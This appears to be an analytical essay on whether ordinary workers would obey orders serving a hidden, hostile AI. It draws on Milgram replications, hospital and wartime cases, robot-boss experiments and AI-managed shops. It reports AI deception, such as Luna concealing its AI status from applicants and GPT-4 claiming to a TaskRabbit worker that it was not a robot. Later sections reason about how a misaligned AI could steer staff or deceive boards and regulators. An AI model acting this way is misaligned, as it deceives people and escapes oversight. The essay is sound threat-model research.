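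In a 2009 replication of Milgram's experiment, Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University stopped each session at 150 volts, after recording whether the volunteer was willing to go on. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's volunteers who went past it had continued to 450 volts, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. In Burger's study, 70% were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. If 79% of that 70% had also continued, about 55% of Burger's volunteers would have reached 450 volts.

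The difference in obedience between Burger's experiment and Milgram's was not statistically significant, according to HealthDay's *Researcher finds most will inflict pain on others if prodded*. Burger had told everyone at least three times that they could quit and keep their $50. He also screened out people who knew Milgram's work and people whom the experiment might harm. In a second version, an actor playing another teacher refused early on, and 63% of the real volunteers still took over from him and continued. One person's refusal made little difference, whereas two refusals had stopped nearly everyone in Milgram's version.

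In Poland, Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues gave 40 men and 40 women a machine with ten buttons. A 2017 summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that 90% pressed all ten. According to *New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017), the researchers chose ten because Milgram's tenth level had looked like a point of no return. But Milgram's tenth switch was marked 150 volts, where refusals were only starting to cluster, so the 90% can't be compared with the 65% who pressed all 30 of his switches.

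*Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Grzyb and Doliński tested whether the authority's sex affects obedience. Of 80 volunteers, half took orders from a male professor and half from a female one. With the man, 90% reached the tenth button, and with the woman, 88% did, a difference of one person. Nearly 800 Polish internet users who imagined the same situation also made no distinction between the two. The researchers suggest that a well-defined role such as professor outweighs the traits of the person who fills it. That agrees with Weber's view that people obey the office, but both professors were human, so the study did not test whether people would obey an AI in the same role.

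### Two hospital studies

Orders given by telephone had little effect in Milgram's laboratory but a strong effect in a real hospital in 1966. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on their wards and claim to be a doctor whose name they did not know. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign for it later. Hofling had made up the drug and put a bottle of it in the cabinet, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Astroten was not on the hospital's approved list, and the rules forbade nurses to act on such a call.

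Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. About half of the 21 said afterwards they had noticed it was too high. When Hofling described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would have refused.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got the opposite result in 1977, when only two of 18 nurses were ready to give an overdose of Valium that a caller had ordered. The caller used the name of a real surgeon at the hospital, and every nurse knew the drug. The nurses were also free to talk to their colleagues.

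Rank and Jacobson's caller was more credible than Hofling's, so doubts about his identity can't explain the refusals. Rank and Jacobson had suspected that Hofling's nurses obeyed because the drug was unfamiliar and they had nobody to consult, and their own result fits that suspicion. But they tested only 18 nurses and changed both conditions at once. Nurses had also become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the studies.

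These studies are more relevant to workers in a captured institution than Milgram's, because the nurses were doing their ordinary jobs and no patient was screaming. An experienced engineer in a power station resembles the nurses who knew Valium, because she knows what the equipment can take and has colleagues nearby to consult. Someone new to a factory that makes a new kind of machine is more like the nurses who were told to give Astroten, an unfamiliar drug. An industrial boom of the kind Binder expects would put a great many people in that position.

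### Why did the volunteers obey?

Milgram attributed obedience to what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes" and no longer feels responsible for what he does. He still cares about doing right, but he now takes that to mean carrying out the task well. One volunteer, whom Milgram called Fred Prozi, protested at 180 volts that he was not going to kill the man. He asked who would take responsibility, was told that the experimenter would, and eventually continued to 450 volts.

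*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a paper that tests the agentic state, also mentions three less dramatic explanations for obedience: people dislike openly defying an authority, the situation takes them by surprise, and they tend to continue what they have started. An employee has months to get over the surprise, but the other two pressures could last as long as the job.

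The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people obey harmful orders because they identify with the authority's purpose, not because they switch off their judgement. They call this theory engaged followership. According to PsyPost's *Human obedience* (2012), they think terrible acts take enthusiasm as well as obedience. A social worker who had kept shocking the learner told Milgram's interviewer that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it".

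The best evidence for this theory comes from the experimenter's fourth reply, "You have no other choice", the only one that is plainly an order. If people obeyed blindly, it should have worked best. But when Burger and two colleagues reviewed the recordings of his replication, they found that every volunteer who heard it refused to continue. One of Milgram's volunteers, a medical technician, replied to it that she was there of her own free will, and stopped. The test isn't fair, though, because the experimenter used the fourth reply only on people who had already resisted three times.

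Le and Caspar (2026) tested the theory directly in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*. An experimenter ordered volunteers to give a victim real, mildly painful shocks. Contrary to the theory's prediction, volunteers who identified more with the experimenter refused as often as those who identified less. Refusal was related instead to how responsible people felt and to their attitudes to authority. This counts against the idea that identification explains why one person obeys and another doesn't. It is weaker evidence about why obedience differs between situations, because everyone in the study served the same purpose, and Haslam and Reicher's argument is largely about what happens when the purpose changes.

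The two theories differ on how workers would respond to learning that their company served a hostile AI. If engaged followership is right, they would lose their reason to obey, though until then a cover story about a worthy goal would make them work harder. If people slip into an agentic state, some would carry on, telling themselves that management was responsible.

Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist who also worked on *Meta-Milgram*, questions how much obedience there is to explain. After studying Milgram's archive, she argued in 2012 that only half of the volunteers fully believed the shocks were real, and that 66% of those believers disobeyed. Milgram had thought nearly everyone was convinced. In his first experiment, volunteers rated the painfulness of the last shocks at 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale. The two accounts are closer than they look, because in a later questionnaire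 56% of Milgram's volunteers said they had fully believed in the shocks, and another 24% said they had doubts but thought the shocks were probably real.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* adds that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience and then reported the results selectively, though it accepts that the experiments show that the situation influences behavior. Perry's objection doesn't apply to experiments with real shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Emilie Caspar wrote that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested, about 3%, refused her orders. The shocks were mild, so this rate can't be compared with refusals at Milgram's supposed 450 volts.

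Perry's finding makes Milgram's experiments weaker evidence that people are knowingly cruel, but they are no less relevant to an AI that hides its aims. The economist Robert Shiller has suggested that the volunteers had learned from experience that when experts call something safe, it usually is. Some of those who doubted the shocks may have reasoned that a university would not let a man come to harm in its laboratory. A captured institution depends on similar trust from employees, who assume that their company would not ask them to do anything dangerous.

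### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The killings by Reserve Police Battalion 101 were real, so nobody can dismiss them as play-acting. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed them in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from what the men told German investigators in the 1960s. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

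About a dozen men stepped forward. Others asked their sergeants for different duties once the shooting had begun, or slipped away. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting. The rest shot about 1,500 people that day. Trapp did not punish those who refused, and Browning knew of no case in which a German who declined to kill unarmed civilians had suffered severely for it.

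Browning attributed much of the men's obedience to conformity. A man who stepped forward to be excused left an ugly job to his comrades and looked weak in front of them. In most of the battalion's later operations, the men drove Jews out of the ghettos and onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others did the killing out of their sight. Browning thought this division of labour made the work much easier for the battalion's men.

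Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, argued that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. If he was right, they largely agreed with the aim, and their conduct is a poor guide to how workers who rejected an AI's aim would behave. Another difference favours the optimists whichever historian is right. The policy did not endanger the policemen or their families, whereas workers who discovered that they were serving a hostile AI would be among its likely victims.

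### Human and machine agents

Most orders that serve a hidden aim would call for something less dramatic than violence, such as a false entry in a ledger. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues measured how often people carry out instructions to cheat. They asked 390 people to write instructions for someone who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. The writers earned more when the reported numbers were higher, so some asked for a string of sixes. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. In a second experiment, the agents reported income subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross.

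The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions about the die and 26% of those about the tax, while GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so carelessness does not explain why people complied less often with the dishonest ones. More than half of the people refused a written request to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. Three other models also complied far more often than people did. Explicitly forbidding misreporting reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

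Suppose a plainly dishonest order has to pass through three agents, each of whom decides independently whether to carry it out. At the compliance rates from the die-roll task, three people would all carry it out about 7% of the time, and three copies of GPT-4 would do so about 80% of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact figures are unreliable. But whenever a company replaces a clerk or middle manager with software, it loses a person who might have refused.

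### When the worker sees no harm

In all these studies, the people who refused had some sign that the order was wrong. They heard a man demand to be let out, recognised an overdose, or read a request to cheat. A technician who replaces a cooling pump for a hostile AI has no such sign.

Milgram's results suggest she would be more likely to comply. Obedience was 30% when the volunteer had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate, 40% when they sat in the same room, and 62.5% when the learner was behind a wall. When the volunteer only read out the words and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. In Milgram's pilot studies, where the learner made no protest, virtually everyone went to 450 volts, although the labels on the switches warned of danger.

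These percentages measure what people do when an order conflicts with their conscience. A worker who doesn't know the aim behind an order faces no such conflict, so none of the percentages estimates how many workers would serve hidden aims. To find out how such a worker would behave, researchers would have to study how people come to suspect an order.

Milgram's volunteers offer a little evidence on how people act when they don't know the real aim of their work. They thought they were helping with research on memory, but the study was about their obedience. By Milgram's figures, after a session of about an hour, over 40% had at least some doubt that the shocks were real. One volunteer, Joseph Dimow, later wrote that he had suspected the real purpose and withdrew early. Yet many of the doubters carried on to the end. A cover story that had to last for years in front of experienced staff would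 meet far more suspicion than Milgram's did, but people can still do as they are told when they suspect something.

The studies apply more directly to workers who have learned the truth and must decide whether to stay. Not all of them would necessarily leave. In Milgram's experiment, 14 of the 40 men refused to continue, which shocked his readers because it was so few. But if the same share of the staff, 35%, left a power station or a chip plant in the same week, the managers would struggle to keep it running. Milgram's volunteers also decided alone, with no newspaper or government telling them to stop.

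## Do people obey a boss they know to be an AI?

In most of the obedience experiments, volunteers took orders from a human. A worker in a captured institution may know that her orders come from an AI, and researchers have begun to test whether that makes people less obedient. So far, people seem to follow a harmless rule from an AI as readily as one from a person, but they seem somewhat less willing to treat somebody unfairly when the order comes from an AI.

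### A harmless rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would give up money to follow a pointless rule that ChatGPT had chosen. In December 2025 they recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 on-screen coins worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, which saved the rest.

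The rule was to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen had changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so obeying cost participants $1.20 of a possible $2. They knew they could press the button at any time and that breaking the rule carried no penalty. Breaking it also harmed nobody else.

About half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others read that another American Prolific user had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% of people followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The researchers had predicted that more people would follow the human's rule, partly because they expected people to feel closer to a fellow human. People did feel closer to other Prolific users, rating them 5.7 on an 11-point scale of closeness and ChatGPT 3.9. The researchers concluded that any real difference in obedience was probably smaller than 6.7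 percentage points.

Neither trust in AI nor a favourable attitude to it predicted who would obey ChatGPT. Beliefs about other people mattered far more. If hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule, about 44% of participants said they would still follow it, whether ChatGPT or a human had chosen it. If nearly everyone disapproved, 74% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80% the human's, a gap that was not statistically significant. About a third said they would obey no matter what others thought. A new recruit's obedience might therefore depend more on whether her colleagues followed the AI's instructions than on her own opinion of AI.

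But the human in this experiment was a stranger with no more right to give orders than ChatGPT had. The result therefore shows that people can be as willing to obey an AI as a stranger, but not whether they would obey it as readily as a manager. Participants may have been obeying the experimenters, since the rule appeared in the official instructions. In an earlier study with the same task, 58% obeyed a rule set by the experimenter, so it seems to make little difference who sets it. Suri and colleagues warn that people might react differently to an AI's rule if it harmed someone, benefited whoever set it, or stayed in force for a long time.

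### An order to treat someone unfairly

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, on unethical instructions that would hurt somebody. They compared how far participants followed the same instruction from a human supervisor and from an AI.

In the first experiment, participants played a personnel officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They read about Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old, and proposed a cut of up to $5,000. Their supervisor then told them that single parents take more days off and that the cut should be $4,151. For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior personnel specialist, and for others it was a computer program called CompNet. In both cases, the supervisor controlled the participant's evaluation, pay rises and promotion. Participants then made a final decision on the cut.

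The researchers measured obedience by how far people moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's. Suppose someone first proposed a cut of $1,000 and the supervisor's instruction was to cut $4,151. On average, people with a human supervisor moved 31% of the way, which would cost Jamie about another $977. People with an AI supervisor moved 24% of the way, which would still cost Jamie about another $756.

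The other experiments changed the supervisor's character or raised the stakes. In the fourth, participants believed they were setting a bonus for a real partner, an unemployed single parent, and the supervisor told them to offer only 8 cents.

| Experiment | Human supervisor | AI supervisor | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Salary cut | 31% | 24% | 0.24 |
| 2. Salary cut, with a basic AI or one said to have emotions | 37% | 27% for both | 0.29 for both |
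| 3. Salary cut, with a human high in empathy and foresight | 42% | 27% | 0.44 |
| 3. Salary cut, with a human low in both | 26% | 27% | 0.06 (not significant) |
| 4. Bonus for a supposedly real partner | 40% | 29% | 0.29 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A *d* of 0.29 is small. It means that a randomly chosen participant with a human supervisor would be more obedient than a randomly chosen participant with an AI supervisor about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

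The researchers' explanation is perceived mind, the extent to which people think a supervisor can plan, reason and feel. In the first experiment, participants credited the AI with much less mind than the human, and those who credited their supervisor with more mind obeyed more. The third experiment supports this explanation, because a human boss with little empathy or foresight had no more influence than the AI. The second experiment counts against it. Giving the AI a human-like voice and describing it as able to feel emotions made people credit it with more mind but didn't make them more obedient. They still credited it with less mind than the human, so the increase may have been too small to affect obedience.

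People who ordinarily do what their superiors tell them without arguing discounted the AI's instructions the most, compared with a human's. Older and more experienced workers also discounted them more than others did. The researchers found these differences by using machine learning to estimate how each participant in the first experiment would have behaved under the other supervisor. If the same is true in real workplaces, a habit of deferring to human bosses would not fully carry over to AI ones.

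### Robots as supervisors

Experiments with robots provide a third kind of evidence, because a robot can stand in the room and urge people on as Milgram's experimenter did. In a well-known early test more than a decade ago, researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a session ended when the volunteer had worked for 80 minutes or had objected five times despite being urged to continue.

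*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) describes an experiment in which some volunteers worked on files for a person in a lab coat and others for Nao, a robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. 86% of people stayed to the end for the human and 46% for the robot. People argued with the robot, proposed compromises and tried to persuade it with logic, and many of them then carried on with the files. The researchers had expected people to more or less ignore it.

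A follow-up, *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, found no sign that the robot's body affected obedience. Under a machine that looked like a computer server, 50% of volunteers continued to the end, about the same share as under the humanoid robot. This result is more relevant to a misaligned AI, which would be more likely to send its orders as text or speech than through a robot with a face.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming test in Poland with a larger humanoid robot called Pepper. This time 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. The narrower gap might mean that people have become more used to taking orders from machines, but the robot and the country were also different. Volunteers under the robot also did less work. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that they renamed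 224 files on average, 37% fewer than the 355 renamed by those under a human.

Three of the same researchers had already put a robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter. In *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor told 20 people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room, and a robot told another 20 to do the same. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, 18 of the 20 in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

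Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a difference of about 15 percentage points between obedience to the robot and obedience to the professor. Because nearly everyone obeyed the professor, obedience to the robot could hardly have been higher, and it would have had to be much lower for the difference to show.

An AI might also be more persuasive if it doesn't act like a boss. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment in which the robot Pepper was more persuasive when researchers introduced it as a helpful peer than when they introduced it as an authority figure.

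### Why the results differ

The results of the coin experiment and the salary experiments are compatible because the tasks were different. Waiting for a plus sign takes no moral judgement, so it doesn't matter whether whoever chose the rule can feel sympathy or think ahead. A participant told to cut a single parent's pay faces a moral decision, and she may tell herself that an experienced human manager has weighed the harm and has reasons she can't see. People give an AI less credit for that kind of judgement, so they are less reassured when the order comes from one.

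Responsibility may also matter. Milgram's experimenter reassured Fred Prozi by accepting responsibility himself. An AI can offer the same reassurance, but nobody can sue it or send it to prison, so a subordinate might reasonably conclude that she would take the blame. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott did not test this explanation.

The distinction between harmless and harmful orders doesn't explain the robot studies, though. People were less willing to rename files for a robot than for a person, even though renaming files hurts nobody. They obeyed the robot as much as the professor when told to shock a stranger, which is as harmful as any order in these experiments.

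Embarrassment may explain the file-renaming result, as Milgram thought it explained why people obeyed less by telephone than in person. A person in a lab coat who says "please continue" can embarrass a bored volunteer in a way that a small robot perhaps can't. In the coin experiment, nobody was in the room to embarrass participants, so the human had no such advantage. If this is right, the proper comparison for an AI that sends orders remotely is a human manager who does the same, and the gap in obedience between them would be smaller than the robot studies suggest.

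The equal results in the shock experiment are harder to explain. Volunteers may have assumed that the university's scientists backed the robot and would not let it hurt anyone. An AI manager in a real company would get authority in the same way, because its staff would assume that the owners had appointed it and were monitoring it.

None of these experiments lasted longer than a couple of hours, and Lanz, Briker and Gerpott published theirs when few people had yet worked with a capable AI. A better test would have an AI give both harmless and harmful orders to the same people after they had worked under it for months.

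### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. The company wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers its earlier work with AI-run vending machines, that it wanted to expose safety problems "before they can cause widespread harm". In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm, each with human staff and an AI manager.

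The shop's manager, Luna, initially ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to open a shop for less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and opening hours, found painters through the review site Yelp, advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. But it failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

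Luna, an AI store manager, did not tell job applicants that it was an AI, according to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*. A summary of Andon Labs' launch post, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, adds that Luna withheld this when it judged that telling applicants would make them less likely to take the job. Apparently, nobody had instructed Luna to deceive them. Whether the truth would have put applicants off is unknown.

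The disguise can't have lasted long, because the shop advertised its AI manager. Andon Market's home page called it San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and quoted "Luna, Owner". The ownership claim was also false, since Luna owned nothing. Andon Labs held the lease and legally employed the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company guaranteed their pay and gave them full legal protections. The launch post, which Fortune quotes, said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added that this was only "for now".

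In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day about matters such as prices, orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input. When it couldn't solve a problem, it asked "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff also approved significant purchases.

The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona applied for the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited the baristas through Indeed and LinkedIn. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the café greets customers as visitors to the first café run by an AI and has a phone on the wall for calling Mona.

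The baristas soon had reason to question Mona's orders. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

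The baristas noticed these mistakes because they knew the kitchen, much as the nurses who knew Valium recognised an overdose. They also felt free to correct their manager and mock it publicly, which many people would hesitate to do to a human boss. That is encouraging for the optimists. But the baristas assumed every odd order was a mistake, and they were right. Staff who have seen an AI buy eggs for a café without a stove can explain the next strange order the same way, even if it serves a hidden aim. Better models should make fewer mistakes, which would make an odd order stand out more.

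Neither business shows that an AI can manage people well. The café had taken in only a little over $5,700 when AP published *The barista is human* (2026), and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a report in September that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The two businesses are even weaker evidence about obedience, because the employees knew that a human company was behind the AI and guaranteed their wages. Anyone who did what Luna asked was also doing what Andon Labs wanted.

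### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of the shop's employees, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. People guided the decision at almost every stage, although news outlets around the world reported it as the first time an AI had fired a human.

Before it hired anyone, Luna had written a staff handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. Luna then forgot the policy. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, although on one day the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

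Andon Labs had to tell Luna to review the attendance records and compare them with Luna's own rules for the shop, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* points out. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People at Andon Labs then checked the legal and ethical issues and dismissed the employee themselves.

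Accounts differ on how much warning the employee had. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna had given repeated warnings. That is hard to reconcile with Luna having let most of the late arrivals pass and forgotten the policy on lateness. The publicity also suited Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company.

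Luna is therefore a poor example of an AI that controls an institution. It had the title of manager, but the company decided when to raise the matter, pushed it towards a firmer answer and kept the final say. The first premise of the pessimist's argument, that the AI controls the source of the orders, was false in this case. Andon Labs attributes the lapse to a weakness of present AI agents, which follow direct instructions but have poor long-term memory and are bad at acting unprompted. The protection this weakness gives would disappear as agents improved, but the company could keep the final say for as long as it chose.

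### Drivers, couriers and people hired by software

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work. Platforms such as Uber and DoorDash use algorithmic management, in which programs assign jobs, set pay, monitor performance and sometimes suspend workers. These programs are much simpler than Luna, but far more people have worked under them, and for years.

Drivers and couriers know that software directs them, but they often don't know why they get a particular instruction. For a 2016 article, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark interviewed Uber drivers and studied their online forums. They found that drivers had to accept or refuse a passenger within seconds, without seeing where the trip would go or what it would pay, and risked losing access to the app if they refused too often. Uber has since begun to show many drivers the fare and destination in advance, but it doesn't explain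 how the app chose them for the trip.

Workers have found many ways to resist. Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers for a 2015 study and found that some switched off the app to avoid unwanted requests, and that drivers used online forums to work out together how the system behaved. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson found Uber drivers in London and New York who arranged to log off at the same time so the app would detect a shortage of cars and raise fares. DoorDash couriers in the United States campaigned to get each other to decline every order that paid less than $7.

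The resistance is mostly about money and control. Drivers assume that the software serves the company's profits, and they resist when its instructions cost them too much. They rarely have a reason to ask whether it serves some other purpose, and the company's greed could explain almost any instruction that puzzled them. Algorithmic management therefore supports the pessimist's view that people will work for years under software whose reasons they can't see. But it also gives the optimist some support, because workers who had never met compared their instructions online and learned things that the company had not told them. If an AI directed many thousands of people, they would have a great deal to compare in the same way.

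AI agents can also hire people for single tasks, and the worker may not know that the customer is software. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Human testers had set up the exchange and helped the model, so the test is better evidence of what a worker might accept than of what an AI would do unaided.

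Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents openly hire people for errands in the physical world. People who sign up expect their customers to be AI agents, but they know only what the agent tells them about an errand's purpose.

### Would an AI gain from hiding that it is the boss?

An AI giving ordinary orders would probably gain little by pretending to be human. People gave up as much money to follow a rule set by ChatGPT as one set by a human, and drivers have for years followed orders from software that nobody presented as a person. Most orders that serve hidden aims would also be ordinary, since the pessimist's argument requires them to look harmless.

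The slow work of Pepper's volunteers suggests that people might still work harder for a human boss. But an AI could get that benefit without impersonating anyone. In Shulman's scenario, sincere human managers give the orders, and their staff would work as hard for them as for any other manager.

Concealment would help more when an order looked wrong. In the salary experiments, people went 7 to 15 percentage points further towards an unethical instruction when it came from a human rather than an AI, unless they thought the human lacked empathy and foresight. But most of their resistance didn't depend on who gave the order, because on average they moved less than halfway for anyone. An AI that needed its staff to do visibly harmful things would face considerable reluctance whether or not they knew it was an AI.

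The AI would have to weigh these gains against the risk of discovery. If a technician finds out that the regional manager she has written to for three years doesn't exist, she will want to know why anyone hid it, and so will everyone she tells. Their questions could lead them to the AI's aims, whereas staff who had always known their manager was an AI would have no such discovery to make. As AI managers become more common, an AI would gain less by pretending to be human, and the pretence would look stranger.

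The AI would have more to gain from deceiving the people above it. Andon Labs kept control of large purchases and dismissals because it knew Luna was an AI and didn't yet trust it. A company that believed Luna was an experienced human manager might have let it fire people without approval. Boards, banks and regulators can apply special checks to an AI only if they know they are dealing with one.

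An AI that has already won its employees' trust can manage them openly. They would then be like the worker with the earpiece, who assumes that the AI answers to the company's owners. Some laws on automated management would require that she be told her boss is an AI, but she would not learn from this whether it answers to the owners.

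## When have ordinary staff served aims that were hidden from them?

Volunteers in an experiment serve someone else's purpose for an hour or two, but swindlers, executives and foreign agents have used other people's work to serve hidden aims for periods ranging from an afternoon to several decades. The deceivers in the six cases below were human, but most of the people they deceived thought they were doing their jobs.

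In four of the cases, staff were wrong about who was giving the orders. Staff at Volkswagen and Bernard Madoff's investment firm knew who was in charge, but most did not know what those people were doing. An AI that impersonated a manager would resemble the impostors, while one that a board had openly put in charge would be more like Madoff.

### The Captain of Köpenick

On 16 October 1906, Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and stopped two squads of soldiers in the north of Berlin. He told the ten soldiers he was acting for the kaiser and ordered them to come with him to Köpenick, a small city on the outskirts. They reached the city hall at about 3.30 p.m. Voigt put guards on the entrances, arrested the mayor and the treasurer, and within an hour had arranged for carriages to take them to the Neue Wache, the main guardhouse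 in central Berlin. He told the remaining soldiers to withdraw at six and disappeared with 3,557 marks from the city's cash box (Schneider, 2022, *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism*).

The soldiers knew only that a man in a captain's uniform had given them an order. The local police, who knew no more than that, controlled the crowd for him. When the mayor asked for a warrant, Voigt reportedly pointed to the soldiers' bayonets. The soldiers had obeyed Voigt because of his uniform, and their presence then led the mayor to obey him too, so each group he deceived made him more convincing to the next.

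The deception ended as soon as the prisoners reached the guardhouse. General Kuno von Moltke, the commandant of Berlin, hurried over to apologise. Hett (2003), in *The “Captain of Köpenick” and the Transformation of German Criminal Justice, 1891–1914*, points out that the officials learned only at the guardhouse that the kaiser had never ordered their arrest. Voigt had chosen the uniform of a regiment based in Potsdam, so he was unlikely to meet its real officers in Berlin. The police caught him ten days later, after a former cellmate informed on him.

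Historians draw different conclusions about Germany from the affair. David Blackbourn thought it demonstrated the Germans' servile mentality about as well as any invented story could. Theatres quickly turned the story into comedy, and Benjamin Ziemann concluded from this that militarism was only a popular role play. Schneider replies that a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, whereas a con works only if the victims believe it, and that Voigt's victims had reason to believe him. In 1890 a senior general had urged a military coup, and the kaiser had told recruits that they must be ready to fire on their own fathers and brothers if he ordered it.

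So an officer arresting a mayor in the kaiser's name was alarming but not unthinkable. If Schneider is right, Voigt's story worked because it fitted what people already believed about their rulers. A misaligned AI would have an easier task in this respect, because people generally expect companies to want things like another power line.

### The hoax police calls

For about ten years from 1994, a man claiming to be a police officer phoned American restaurants and grocery shops and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search their own employees. German militarism can't explain why restaurant managers in small American towns obeyed him. Police forces and newspapers learned of more than 70 such calls in 30 states.

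In April 2004, an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, kept an 18-year-old employee in an office for more than three hours while a caller made increasingly abusive demands. A maintenance worker refused to take part and said something was wrong. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, who the caller had claimed was on another line. Her boss had been asleep and knew nothing about it. The police later arrested David Stewart, and the calls stopped, but a jury acquitted him.

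The assistant manager did not know whose orders she was following, but she could see that following them was harming the young woman in front of her. In that respect she is more like Milgram's volunteers than like the technician who repairs a pump. The pessimist's argument doesn't require anyone to obey orders this disturbing.

The case is more useful for its ten-year duration, which suggests that how long a deception can be repeated depends partly on whether its victims can find each other. No single call lasted longer than a few hours, but the manager of one restaurant presumably seldom heard what had happened in another. McDonald's had already faced lawsuits over earlier calls. In 2007 a Kentucky jury awarded the Mount Washington employee $6.1 million, after her lawyers argued that the company had known about the hoaxes and failed to warn its restaurants adequately. Uber drivers, by contrast,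 share information in online forums every day.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's emissions cheating took place under the company's real managers. In 2006, engineers developing a diesel engine for the American market realised that it would not meet the limits on nitrogen oxides within the constraints the company had set. They used software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run cleanly only during them. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 11 million cars worldwide eventually had such software.

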